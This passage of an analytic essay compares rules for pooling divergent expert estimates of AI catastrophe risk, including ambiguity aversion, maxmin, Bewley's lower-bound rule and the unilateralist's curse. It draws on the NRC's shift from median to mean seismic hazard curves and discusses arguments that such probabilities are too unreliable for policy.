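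A calculation with the advisers at 10% and 0.1% shows the effect. The government trusts them equally, and the measure again removes a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. For φ it uses a form that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant aversion to ambiguity,

φ(x) = −(1/a) e^(−ax),

where a is the strength of the aversion. Without the measure, the expected loss is 100 if the worried adviser is right and 1 if the other is. With a = 0.01, the government averages e^(0.01 × 100) and e^(0.01 × 1), which are 2.718 and 1.010, and gets 1.864. The natural logarithm of 1.864 is 0.623, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 62.3. The government therefore regards its position as just as bad as a known expected loss of 62.3, although the plain average is only 50.5.

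With the measure, the two expected losses fall to 90 and 0.9, and the same steps give 55.1, plus the cost. So the government would pay up to 62.3 − 55.1 = 7.2 for the measure, which amounts to acting at any threshold up to 7.2%. Other values of a give:

| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Highest threshold at which the government acts |
|---|---|
| None | 5.05% |
| 0.001 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 7.2% |
| 0.05 | 9.9% |
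| Unlimited (maxmin) | 10% |

The arithmetic mean would also give a threshold of 7.2% if the worried adviser had about 72% of the weight. The other adviser still counts, and would get more weight if the government had better reasons to believe them.

Klibanoff and colleagues object to maxmin mainly because it doesn't separate what people believe from how cautious they are. If one government uses a wider set of estimates than another, it might have less information, or it might have the same information and be more afraid of error. In Klibanoff and colleagues' own model, the weights μ represent beliefs and φ represents caution, so an official who wants more caution has to argue for it openly.

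But the maxmin government said it didn't have these weights. A government that can put a number on each adviser's credibility could just use those numbers to average the probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a 20% guess that a particular expert is the best informed is much less firm than a 20% chance in a lottery, and that a careful person might want to treat the two differently.

This caution leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose one of three events will happen. Event A has a known probability of 1/3, and B and C share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. People who dislike ambiguity typically prefer a prize on A to the same prize on B, because the chance of A is known. They also prefer a prize on "B or C" to one on "A or C", because "B or C" has a known chance of 2/3. Yet the second choice is the first with a prize for C added to both options. Under the sure-thing principle,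 one of the foundations of standard decision theory, adding the same prize to both options should never reverse a preference. Klibanoff and colleagues accept that the case for breaking the principle is debatable, and claim only that many people would stand by their choices after thinking them over.

It can also cost money. A government with a = 0.01 would pay 7 for a measure that saves an expected 5.05. If it did that for ten thousand separate risks and its weights were right, it would almost certainly spend more than it saved. This long-run argument doesn't apply to a single risk that could end everything, but L already includes the size of the disaster, so any extra caution has to come from doubt about the probabilities.

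### When the precaution has dangers of its own

So far the highest estimate has been the worst case for both options, but in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory each option has its own worst case, and these can differ. Someone judging a bet on black supposes that the urn whose mix of colours is unknown holds as few black balls as possible, and when judging a bet on red, the same person supposes that it holds as few red ones as possible.

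A halt to AI training could have dangers of its own. It might let a less careful country take the lead, or delay the tools that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. Suppose three advisers estimate the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, with and without a halt, and all the catastrophes are equally bad:

| | Training continues | Training halts |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who fears loss of control | 10% | 1% |
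| Adviser who fears misuse of AI | 10% | 1% |
| Adviser who fears a careless rival | 0.1% | 12% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Worst case | 10% | 12% |

Leaving aside its other drawbacks, a halt is the better choice according to two of the three advisers, and also if their estimates are averaged using the arithmetic mean. Under maxmin, continuing is the better choice, because the worst credible risk estimate for halting is higher than the worst for continuing. That deciding estimate for halting comes from an adviser who is not pessimistic about AI and puts the risk of continuing at only 0.1%.

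A government that compares the highest estimate of AI risk with a threshold is following maxmin only if the measure it is considering carries no serious danger of its own, or one that everyone agrees on. This is a fair assumption for a research grant or for testing models before release, but much less safe for a worldwide halt. People who demand that governments plan for the worst case should expect opponents of a halt to make the same demand about the halt's own dangers.

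### Acting only if every estimate meets the threshold

At the other extreme, a government could act only if every credible estimate meets the threshold, so that the lowest one decides. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, gives the best-known theory that leads to this rule. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties without them.

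Standard theory assumes that people can rank any two options or are indifferent between them. Bewley drops this assumption. In his theory, one option beats another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. If it is higher under some probabilities and lower under others, the two options can't be compared. He also assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless another option beats it in this sense.

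Suppose someone's probabilities for an event run from 0.1% to 10%, and a ticket pays $1,000 if it happens. They will buy a ticket for less than $1 and issue one for more than $100. At prices in between, they do neither. Bewley thought this might explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. On his account, two people bet only if one's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

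A safety measure is a kind of insurance. Bewley notes that people who follow maxmin would be very likely to buy insurance, while those who follow his own theory might not, even with the same set of probabilities. On the seven-adviser panel, the measure that costs 1 is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is 60% but not if it is 0.01%, so the maxmin government buys it and Bewley's government leaves things as they are.

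The lower-bound rule has an obvious political appeal. A government that bans or taxes something because of a risk burdens people who may think the risk is imaginary. If it acts only when even the most sceptical credible adviser would act, nobody within the range of credible opinion can complain of being burdened because of someone else's fears. This matters more for a drastic measure such as a halt to training, which would make some people lose their jobs or companies, than for a modest grant.

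Letting the lowest estimate decide gives one optimist a veto. With a threshold of 1%, the adviser whose estimate is 0.01% could block the measure even if the other six all said 60%. The measure removes a tenth of a risk of losing 1,000, so it would have to cost no more than 0.01, one hundredth of its actual price, to satisfy that adviser.

If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000 and the cost were still 1, the threshold would be 0.01% and the measure would pass unanimously. Someone who believes, as Growiec and Prettner do, that humanity should pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction may therefore find that the lower-bound rule permits quite a lot of action. But the sceptical adviser has to agree about the size of the loss and how well the measure would work. Bewley's test covers both kinds of disagreement if the government adds them to the set, and each addition makes unanimity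 harder to reach.

### Which side has to prove its case?

In Bewley's model, the decision can depend on what counts as the status quo. Suppose the measure is a halt to training and the threshold is 2%. If training continues by default, the government can impose a halt only when all seven estimates are at least 2%, and three are lower. If a halt applies by default, training can resume only when all seven are below 2%, and four are higher. The same estimates therefore keep training going in the first case and keep it halted in the second. This happens at any threshold above 0.01% and up to 60%.

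Moving the burden of proof therefore makes the highest estimate decide instead of the lowest, and moves the veto from the least worried adviser to the most worried one.

Bewley's theory doesn't settle which default is right. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and says that choosing something that can't be compared with the status quo would be equally rational. In one version of his theory, the status quo is whatever people had planned to do before a new alternative appeared. An AI company can accurately say that it had planned to train its next model, which makes the halt the new alternative. Its critics can say, just as accurately, that people had planned to go on living without superhuman AI, which makes the model the new alternative.

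The argument about coercion doesn't settle which estimate should decide, either. A halt imposes losses on sceptics because of a danger they don't believe in, but continued training exposes worried people to that danger without their consent. A principle against imposing contested beliefs on others therefore counts against both halting and continuing, unless one thinks that interfering with a company is worse than putting strangers at risk.

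One argument for putting the burden on developers is that they know the most about their own systems, including the results of unpublished tests. If training stops until they have made the case for safety, they have a strong reason to produce that evidence, whereas a company that may continue until others prove a danger has some reason to withhold it. Aircraft makers already have to show that a design is safe before it can carry passengers.

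The case against this is that perhaps no evidence would be good enough. Engineers can test a wing until it breaks, but nobody knows which test would lower an adviser's estimate from 60% to below 2%. A temporary halt could then become permanent, and all the benefits of AI would be lost because of one person's opinion. The government could put the burden of proof on whichever choice is harder to undo. That would usually be continuing, because the government can lift a halt but can't reverse an extinction. But if the halt let a careless rival take the lead, that lead might be hard to undo too.

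An example in Bewley's paper points to a weakness in any default. Someone expects an income of 3 or 5 next year and thinks the chance of the lower figure is between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2 to spend now, without considering that anyone might offer insurance, and then an insurer appears. Buying insurance would help if the chance of low income is 1/3 but hurt if it is 1/6, so they refuse out of inertia. Yet a plan from the start to borrow slightly more and insure if possible would have been better at every probability in the range. A government that plans its AI policy first and considers safety measures one by one afterwards could make the same mistake, rejecting measures that every adviser would have included in the original plan.

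### What happens as the panel grows

Adding a person to the panel can never lower the highest estimate or raise the lowest. Suppose a hundred more advisers join the original seven and all of them say 3%. The arithmetic mean drops from 14.1% to 3.7%, but the highest estimate is still 60% and the lowest is still 0.01%, so the decision stays the same under either rule.

Extreme answers also become more likely in a larger group. If one informed person in fifty would put the risk at 50% or more, a randomly chosen panel of seven has a 13% chance of including such a person. A panel of fifty has a 64% chance, and a panel of two hundred has a 98% chance. The 2023 survey of AI researchers was large enough to include answers of both 0% and 100%. A government that followed the highest answer would take any measure worth taking if catastrophe were certain, and one that followed the lowest would never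 take any.

Both rules therefore work only for a panel that is small or has strict criteria for who counts as credible, and those criteria then determine nearly the whole result. Admitting one doubtful adviser shifts an average by a limited amount, but under either of these rules it can decide whether to act. So it is especially important to fix the criteria before anyone gives an estimate.

A government could ignore the adviser with the most extreme estimate and follow the next most extreme. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes decision-makers who leave out the most optimistic expert because they suspect overoptimism, or the most pessimistic for the opposite reason. On the panel of seven, leaving out the most worried adviser lowers the deciding estimate from 60% to 25%, and leaving out the least worried raises it from 0.01% to 0.1%. Neither change affects the result at thresholds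 from 1% to 10%, but a single adviser with an extreme estimate can no longer decide alone.

In a large group, dropping one person hardly helps, because the next most extreme estimate is likely to be almost as extreme. It works better to require a fixed share of the panel. For example, the government could act if at least a tenth of the panel put the risk at or above the threshold. This rule still leans towards caution, and it doesn't become easier to satisfy just because the panel grows. But it replaces the search for a worst case with a vote that has a low quota, and somebody has to justify setting that quota at a tenth.

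### When the lowest estimate decides by accident

Even if nobody adopts the lower-bound rule, the lowest estimate can decide whenever several developers are each able to build a dangerous system and each relies on its own judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses such situations. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet is cooled anyway because one decides that the benefits exceed the costs.

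In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability q of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, q is about 16%. The chance of a mistake is then about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten, even though no agent in the model is selfish or has biased estimates. The most favourable estimate, which decides the outcome, gets further from the truth as the group grows, whereas an average would tend to get closer.

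The same calculation works for AI risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% probability that training a certain model leads to catastrophe, and each developer would refuse to train it if they put the probability at 2% or more. Suppose also that their estimates of the odds are typically wrong by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 log-odds). A single developer then has a 21% chance of getting an estimate below 2% and going ahead. With five developers acting separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 68%.

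That figure assumes the errors are independent. If all five developers relied on the same research, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 21%. Their thresholds may also differ, since a company that stands to gain more from a new model may accept a higher risk. Whether the model is trained then depends on the developer whose estimate is furthest below its own threshold, which isn't always the one with the lowest estimate.

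Selection could make the unilateralist's curse worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to undertake an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. People who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 60% rarely start companies to build AI. Even a vote among existing developers would therefore leave out many of the people who thought building it was too dangerous.

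A similar problem arises when any member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a veto, and the giantess in Norse myth who kept the god Baldr in the underworld by refusing to weep for him. A treaty to halt AI training that needed every developer's signature would let the least worried developer block it. The lower-bound rule likewise gives each adviser on a panel a veto, and the more advisers there are, the greater the chance that one will block the measure by mistake.

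Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Developers can do this by sharing evidence before deciding, or by each asking what it would mean to be the only one willing to go ahead. If all the others have similar information and have judged the model too dangerous, the most likely explanation is that the one who disagrees has made an error. Winning bidders at auctions face a related problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that they may have paid more than anyone else thought the item was worth.

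The required caution can be large. In one version of the model, the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and a sole agent should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If there are two agents, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, each should wait for at least 1. For people who can't do this calculation, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which is the median rule. If the seven advisers were developers, a vote would stop the training at a threshold of 2% but allow it at 5%. If each decided independently, at least three would go ahead at either threshold.

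Groups sometimes hold back together. In 1974 many American biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety rules. They agreed on the rules the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California. But the biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies have.

The main objection to the principle of conformity comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without wide consent have usually done good, and emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this may be true. They discuss Ellsberg, who also devised the urn problem and who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if he had decided by imagining a vote among them,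 he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that obedience. Their clearest example of a failure is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland, but Australia survived. Past cases are weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because there would be no survivors to record a unilateral act that killed everyone, and a long run of benefits would not make up for such an act.

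The curse also assumes that developers care only about the common good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though achieving it has negative expected value for them, so the race doesn't require any of them to underestimate the danger. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes one person who puts the danger at more than 10% within the next decade and still believes that Anthropic is trying its best.

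Sharing estimates can help developers who disagree about the risk, but it does little for those who already agree that the risk is high and fear losing to each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that binding companies to their promises, limiting resources and adding a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. If racing is the main problem, a government that doesn't want the lowest estimate to decide has to change what companies gain by going ahead, as well as what they believe about the risk.

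## How did nuclear regulators choose between the mean and the median?

American nuclear regulators have pooled experts' estimates of very rare events for decades, using both the median and the arithmetic mean. In 1997 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a method, based on the median estimate, for choosing the earthquake that a new plant must withstand. In 2007 it published an alternative based on the mean. The mean and the median can differ by a factor of five or more, but the NRC also changed the threshold. On one set of estimates, the new method requires a plant to withstand somewhat weaker shaking than the old one.

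### From expert opinions to hazard curves

As Baker (2015) explains in *Intro to PSHA*, engineers first need to know the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level, for a range of levels. A graph of these probabilities is a hazard curve, and it falls as the shaking gets stronger. To calculate a point on the curve, an analyst lists the possible earthquakes by size and distance, multiplies the yearly rate of each by the chance that it would shake the site harder than level x, and adds the results:

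H(x) = Σ (yearly rate of earthquake i) × P(shaking > x if earthquake i happens).

East of the Rocky Mountains, analysts usually can't link earthquakes to known faults, as they often can in coastal California. Experts there have to judge where large earthquakes might happen, how often, and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. Each combination of judgments produces its own hazard curve, so the regulator has to combine different probabilities for the same level of shaking.

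In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the NRC assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC then paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rockies. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that eleven experts drew maps of earthquake zones and estimated the rates within them, while five others supplied models of ground motion. The laboratory then simulated the hazard for each of the 55 pairings of a zone expert with a ground-motion expert. At the NRC's suggestion, a group of power companies funded a separate study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). That study covered 56 of the sites and used six teams instead of individual experts.

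### Why the means disagreed

The two studies' mean curves often differed greatly, while their medians were closer together. A few experts' unusually high inputs can cause this by dominating the mean without changing the median.

The way Livermore questioned its experts also raised the mean. The number of earthquakes per year, N, typically falls with magnitude m according to

log₁₀ N = a − bm.

Livermore had asked the experts for a and b, and for their uncertainty about each. But a modest uncertainty about b becomes a huge uncertainty about large earthquakes. For example, if a is 3 and b could equally well be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, the yearly rates are:

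| Value of b | Magnitude 4 | Magnitude 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.0025 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.016 | 0.000004 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.00087 |

The mean is 2.5 times the median at magnitude 4 and nearly nine times the median at magnitude 7.

In 1992 and 1993, Livermore interviewed the experts again, this time asking them directly for earthquake rates at two magnitudes, one small and one near the largest they thought possible. Sobel reports that their preferred values changed little but their uncertainty shrank a great deal. The new answers alone cut the mean hazard for shaking of 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) about fivefold. Together with new ground-motion models, they cut it by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site, and brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's.

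Much of the old mean therefore came from high earthquake rates that the experts had implied unintentionally. An average of AI catastrophe estimates could have the same problem if some of the highest estimates come from multiplying guesses that nobody checked against the overall probability they imply.

Even after the revision, the mean and median were far apart. At the Arkansas site, Livermore's yearly probabilities, in chances per million, were:

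| Shaking | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 78 | 540 | 2,010 | 1,273 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 g | 6.0 | 56 | 304 | 202 | 3.6 |
| 0.31 g | 0.78 | 10.4 | 74 | 49 | 4.7 |
| 0.41 g | 0.28 | 4.6 | 36 | 24 | 5.3 |
| 1.02 g | 0.003 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 10.4 |

At 0.31 g the mean is 4.7 times the median, the same ratio as on the seven-adviser panel (14.1% and 3%).

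### Whose opinions the curves should represent

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored a seven-member committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how seismic hazard studies should use experts. After four years, the committee set out a procedure in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Engineers still call it the SSHAC procedure, and the NRC updated its guidance on it in 2018.

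The aim is to represent the "informed technical community", meaning the range of views that specialists in general would hold if they had studied the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. Experts acting as proponents may argue for their own models, but evaluators have to judge everyone's models, including ones they dislike. There are four levels of study, ranging from a small team reviewing the literature to a facilitator leading a panel of evaluators through a series of workshops. A National Academies panel that reviewed the procedure warned that the full version was costly and would almost certainly be used only for major critical facilities.

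This aim is a reason to weight advisers unequally. On the seven-adviser panel, the adviser who says 60% has a seventh of the weight. If a facilitator concluded that only one informed specialist in fifty would hold that view, and divided the rest of the weight equally among the other six advisers, the arithmetic mean would fall from 14.1% to 7.5%, and the measure would fail at a threshold of 10%. The facilitator would have decided the outcome by judging the views of a community that never meets, which is why the procedure also calls for independent reviewers.

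SSHAC studies produce a weighted set of hazard curves, so the regulator still has to choose which number to compare with its limit.

### The median guide of 1997

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.165, published in March 1997, explains how to set the "safe shutdown earthquake", the shaking during which a plant's essential equipment must keep working. Meyer (1996) circulated the staff's marked-up text of the guide in *Office Concurrence on Final Rule Entitled "Reactor Site Criteria"*.

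The staff based the threshold on existing plants. They chose 29 fairly recent ones east of the Rockies and used Livermore's median curves to find the yearly probability of shaking stronger than each plant was designed for. For each plant, they averaged the probabilities at two frequencies of vibration, 5 and 10 cycles per second. The middle result of the 29 was 9.2 in a million, which they rounded to 1 in 100,000. For a new plant, the design earthquake would be the level of shaking with a median yearly probability of 1 in 100,000.

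Half of the 29 plants had a higher probability than the middle one, so the threshold did not mark a level of risk that the NRC considered intolerable. The staff argued that recent designs were conservative enough to serve as a standard. They gave no argument for the median in the appendix that sets the threshold. But they had calculated the threshold from Livermore's results and wanted to apply it to EPRI's as well, which would have been harder to justify with means because the two sets of means disagreed so much.

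A threshold calculated from medians only makes sense when applied to medians. At the Arkansas site, the median probability of shaking above 0.41 g is 4.6 in a million and the mean is 24 in a million. With a limit of 10 in a million, a plant designed for 0.41 g would pass if regulators used the median and fail if they used the mean.

The staff also planned to recalculate the threshold if new methods or data changed the hazard estimates significantly. If new models tripled the probabilities at every site, the threshold would triple too, and new plants would have the same design earthquakes as before. So the method kept new plants about as safe as recent ones, but couldn't show whether recent ones were safe enough. This mattered because, according to NRC's *Issue 199*, later data suggested that the hazard at some eastern plants was higher than previously estimated.

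### The mean guide of 2007

NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), also called Regulatory Guide 1.208, defines its target by damage to the plant. The target is a mean yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 that an earthquake brings a structure to the onset of significant inelastic deformation, where it begins to bend permanently but is still well short of collapse.

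To reach the target, an engineer finds the shaking with a mean yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and multiplies it by a design factor:

design factor = the larger of 1 and 0.6 × A^0.8,

where A is the shaking at 1 in 100,000 divided by the shaking at 1 in 10,000. If the rarer shaking is twice as strong, the factor is 1.04, and if it is four times as strong, the factor is 1.82. (For ratios above 4.2, the guide uses a different calculation.)

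The factor corrects a weakness of the older method. Two plants could have the same probability of shaking beyond their design but very different chances of damage, because rare earthquakes could be only slightly stronger than the design earthquake at one site and much stronger at the other. The NRC wanted the risk of damage, rather than the probability of shaking, to be consistent across sites.

This explains why the NRC changed what it measured, but not why it chose the mean over the median, and the guide gives no explicit reason for that choice. The mean suits the new target better because the yearly chance of damage is a sum over all levels of shaking and, unlike medians, means can be added, as the example of three advisers with different causes of catastrophe showed. The NRC still asks companies to report the median and four other percentiles alongside the mean, so reviewers can see how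 much the models disagree.

The effect of the change can be estimated from Livermore's 1993 figures. The table gives the design shaking at four sites under the 1997 method, under the same method with the mean substituted for the median, and under the 2007 method:

| Site | 1997 method (median, 1 in 100,000) | Mean at 1 in 100,000 | 2007 method (mean, 1 in 10,000, times design factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
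| Arkansas | 0.31 g | 0.57 g | 0.28 g |
| Beaver Valley | 0.33 g | 0.67 g | 0.32 g |
| Bellefonte | 0.40 g | 0.57 g | 0.28 g |
| Big Rock Point | 0.22 g | 0.40 g | 0.18 g |

If the NRC had changed only the pooling rule, the shaking that plants must be designed to withstand would have risen by between 43% and 100%. Because it also changed the probability level and added the design factor, the requirement falls by between 5% and 29%. Someone who knew only that the NRC had moved from the median to the much higher mean could easily guess, wrongly, that the requirement rose. These figures use peak acceleration and old hazard estimates, while real applications use newer estimates and many frequencies of vibration, so they don't show what any actual plant had to do.

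During public consultation on the 2007 guide, the engineering company Bechtel called the move to the performance-based approach the most important change. The NRC told an industry group that it would continue to accept the 1997 method as an alternative. In principle, a company could therefore have calculated both results and applied under whichever guide was more convenient. This left companies some freedom, but much less than if they could have chosen any pooling rule after seeing the estimates, because both methods were public and had their own thresholds.

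### The dispute over means and fractiles

Earthquake engineers call the median and other percentiles fractiles. In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued that regulators of critical facilities should use fractiles instead of the mean, and Roger Musson replied in defence of the mean.

With a fractile, the regulator knows how much confidence the experts' models support. If a plant meets its limit on the 85th-percentile curve, it meets the limit under models with 85% of the weight. The mean doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile, and it can depend heavily on a few extreme models, especially for the strongest shaking. At the Arkansas site, the mean is 2.4 times the median for weak shaking and more than ten times the median for shaking above 1 g.

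Supporters of the mean can point out that a regulator who wants more caution can set a lower limit. They can also rely on the total-probability argument, which treats each weight as the chance that a model is right. But the weights are often rough ratings of how good the models are. An expert who gives a doubtful model a weight of 5% to acknowledge that it exists may not believe it has a 5% chance of being right.

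Another argument against fractiles is that they depend on how analysts describe their ignorance. A National Academies panel compared two ways of modelling earthquakes in a region where nobody knows the faults. An analyst can assume that earthquakes occur at random across the region, or that there are particular faults with unknown locations. The mean hazard is about the same either way, but the fractiles can be very different.

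In a simplified case, a region has ten places where a dangerous earthquake could strike, one of them beside a nuclear plant, and such an earthquake strikes the region once in 10,000 years on average. If each earthquake is equally likely to strike any of the ten places, the yearly probability beside the plant is 1 in 100,000, and the median and the mean agree. But if all the earthquakes come from a single fault, which is equally likely to be in any of the ten places, there is a 10% chance that the yearly probability beside the plant is 1 in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The mean is still 1 in 100,000, but the median is zero. The plant's owner knows equally little about next year's danger in both cases, so it is hard to see why the plant's design should differ.

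The same ambiguity affects estimates of AI risk. In the earlier example, the adviser who says 10% thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be hard to control and expects almost no risk otherwise, so the weighted median of the two scenarios is close to zero. A government that asks advisers for scenarios and takes a weighted median could therefore get a very different answer from one that asks each adviser for a single number.

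Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor also argue that the current approach, which uses the mean, is not sensitive to uncertainty in the hazard and discourages thorough site investigation. The argument has some merit. If the weights are genuine probabilities, the owner can't expect an investigation to lower the mean, because good and bad surprises balance out on average. With a high fractile, such as the 85th percentile, reducing the uncertainty will often lower the shaking the plant must be designed to withstand, so the owner has more reason to investigate. The median can be worse than the mean. When a few high estimates keep the mean above the median, an investigation that settled the question would raise the median on average, so an owner might prefer not to investigate. In the Livermore revision, asking the experts better questions lowered the mean a lot, but only because the earlier answers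 had overstated their uncertainty.

### What AI regulators would lack

Livermore's experts could check their estimates against 30 to 40 years of instrument readings and about 300 years of historical accounts. That is far too short a period to observe an event with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, but it constrains the rates of smaller earthquakes, from which analysts extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody has an equivalent record of small losses of control over AI from which to estimate how often large ones would happen, and it isn't clear that the frequencies of small and large losses would follow a single curve.

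The experts also agreed that hazard depends on where and how often earthquakes happen and how shaking travels. Livermore could therefore trace much of its high mean to their answers about a and b, and ask about those again. People whose estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are as far apart as 0.01% and 60% often don't agree on which quantities matter, so it is much harder to identify which question to ask again.

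Regulators can agree on a framework that is wrong. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that nobody has validated the method by objective testing and that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics. Direct testing is nearly impossible at the probabilities regulators use. If an event has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 at each plant, the expected number of events across a hundred plants over fifty years is only 0.05, so observing none would provide almost no evidence about whether the mean or the median was the better guide.

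The NRC's other advantage is its authority to publish a pooling rule and a threshold together before a company applies to build a plant, and to ask for new calculations when the evidence changes. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, it asked the operators of all American power reactors to reassess their earthquake hazards using current guidance. The companies that made AI commitments at Seoul in 2024 choose their own thresholds, and a threshold based on a model's capabilities doesn't commit them to any rule for pooling risk estimates.

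## Can the decision be made without one pooled number?

Some critics think governments shouldn't pool estimates of AI catastrophe because no estimate is reliable enough to use. The best-known version of this argument is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They reissued the essay in autumn 2026, adding that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. If they are right, governments need another way to decide. Several exist, but each still depends on how much weight different people's views get.

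### Why the numbers may be too weak to use

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like AI killing everyone has happened before. A good theory can sometimes stand in for past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might defend with a good track record.

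They argue that no track record could be long enough. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. For us to be 95% sure that the first gets the better log score, each would need to answer about a hundred million questions. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

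Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the log score, or about 1,000 if every event had a probability below 1%. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but the objection still holds in practice because nobody has a thousand settled questions about AI disasters.

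Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling helps, because the forecasters may share the same biases. They also note that when a forecaster has a range of probabilities in mind, scoring rules reward reporting the mean of that range, although the median might be closer to what the forecaster believes. They treat this as a possible source of inflated estimates. But the dispute between the mean and the median is the same for one forecaster as for a group, and on the total-probability argument the mean is the right number for calculating expected losses.

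Their conclusion is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They think a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess about extinction can't provide one. They therefore reject limits on AI development and recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

### What declining to use a number implies

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject each measure. If it rejects one with a threshold of 2%, and accepts the cost and benefit figures behind that threshold, it is acting as if the risk were below 2%. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, finds unstated numbers in Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. She asks how much restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction, since they say it probably would, and which range of estimates they want policies to suit.

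Ignorance doesn't make a risk small. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that we should go ahead with AI because nobody can predict what it will do. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, he argues, nobody could predict what would happen, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. He also says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, but this can't work for every statement at once. Someone totally uncertain about extinction, disempowerment without extinction, and a safe outcome would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%.

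Whether uncertainty should raise or lower an estimate depends on what mistakes usually lead to. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, contrasts aviation, where a disaster usually takes several failures at once, with new software, which usually fails at first. If advanced AI is like new software, not understanding it is a reason to raise the estimate. A commenter replies that AI catastrophe requires several steps: people build the systems, the systems rebel, they win, and they then kill or enslave everyone. To reach 90% overall, a forecaster needs to be about 97% sure of each step. This is a fair objection to very high estimates, but it doesn't support very low ones. Giving each step a 50% chance yields 6.25%, which still meets a 5% threshold.

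Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they aren't assuming a low risk, only placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That position is consistent, but it has the same effect as acting on the lowest estimate from a panel that always includes someone who puts the risk near zero.

People who distrust the estimates often still favour some over others. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times. Yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the more worried experts, which amounts to giving the superforecasters most of the weight.

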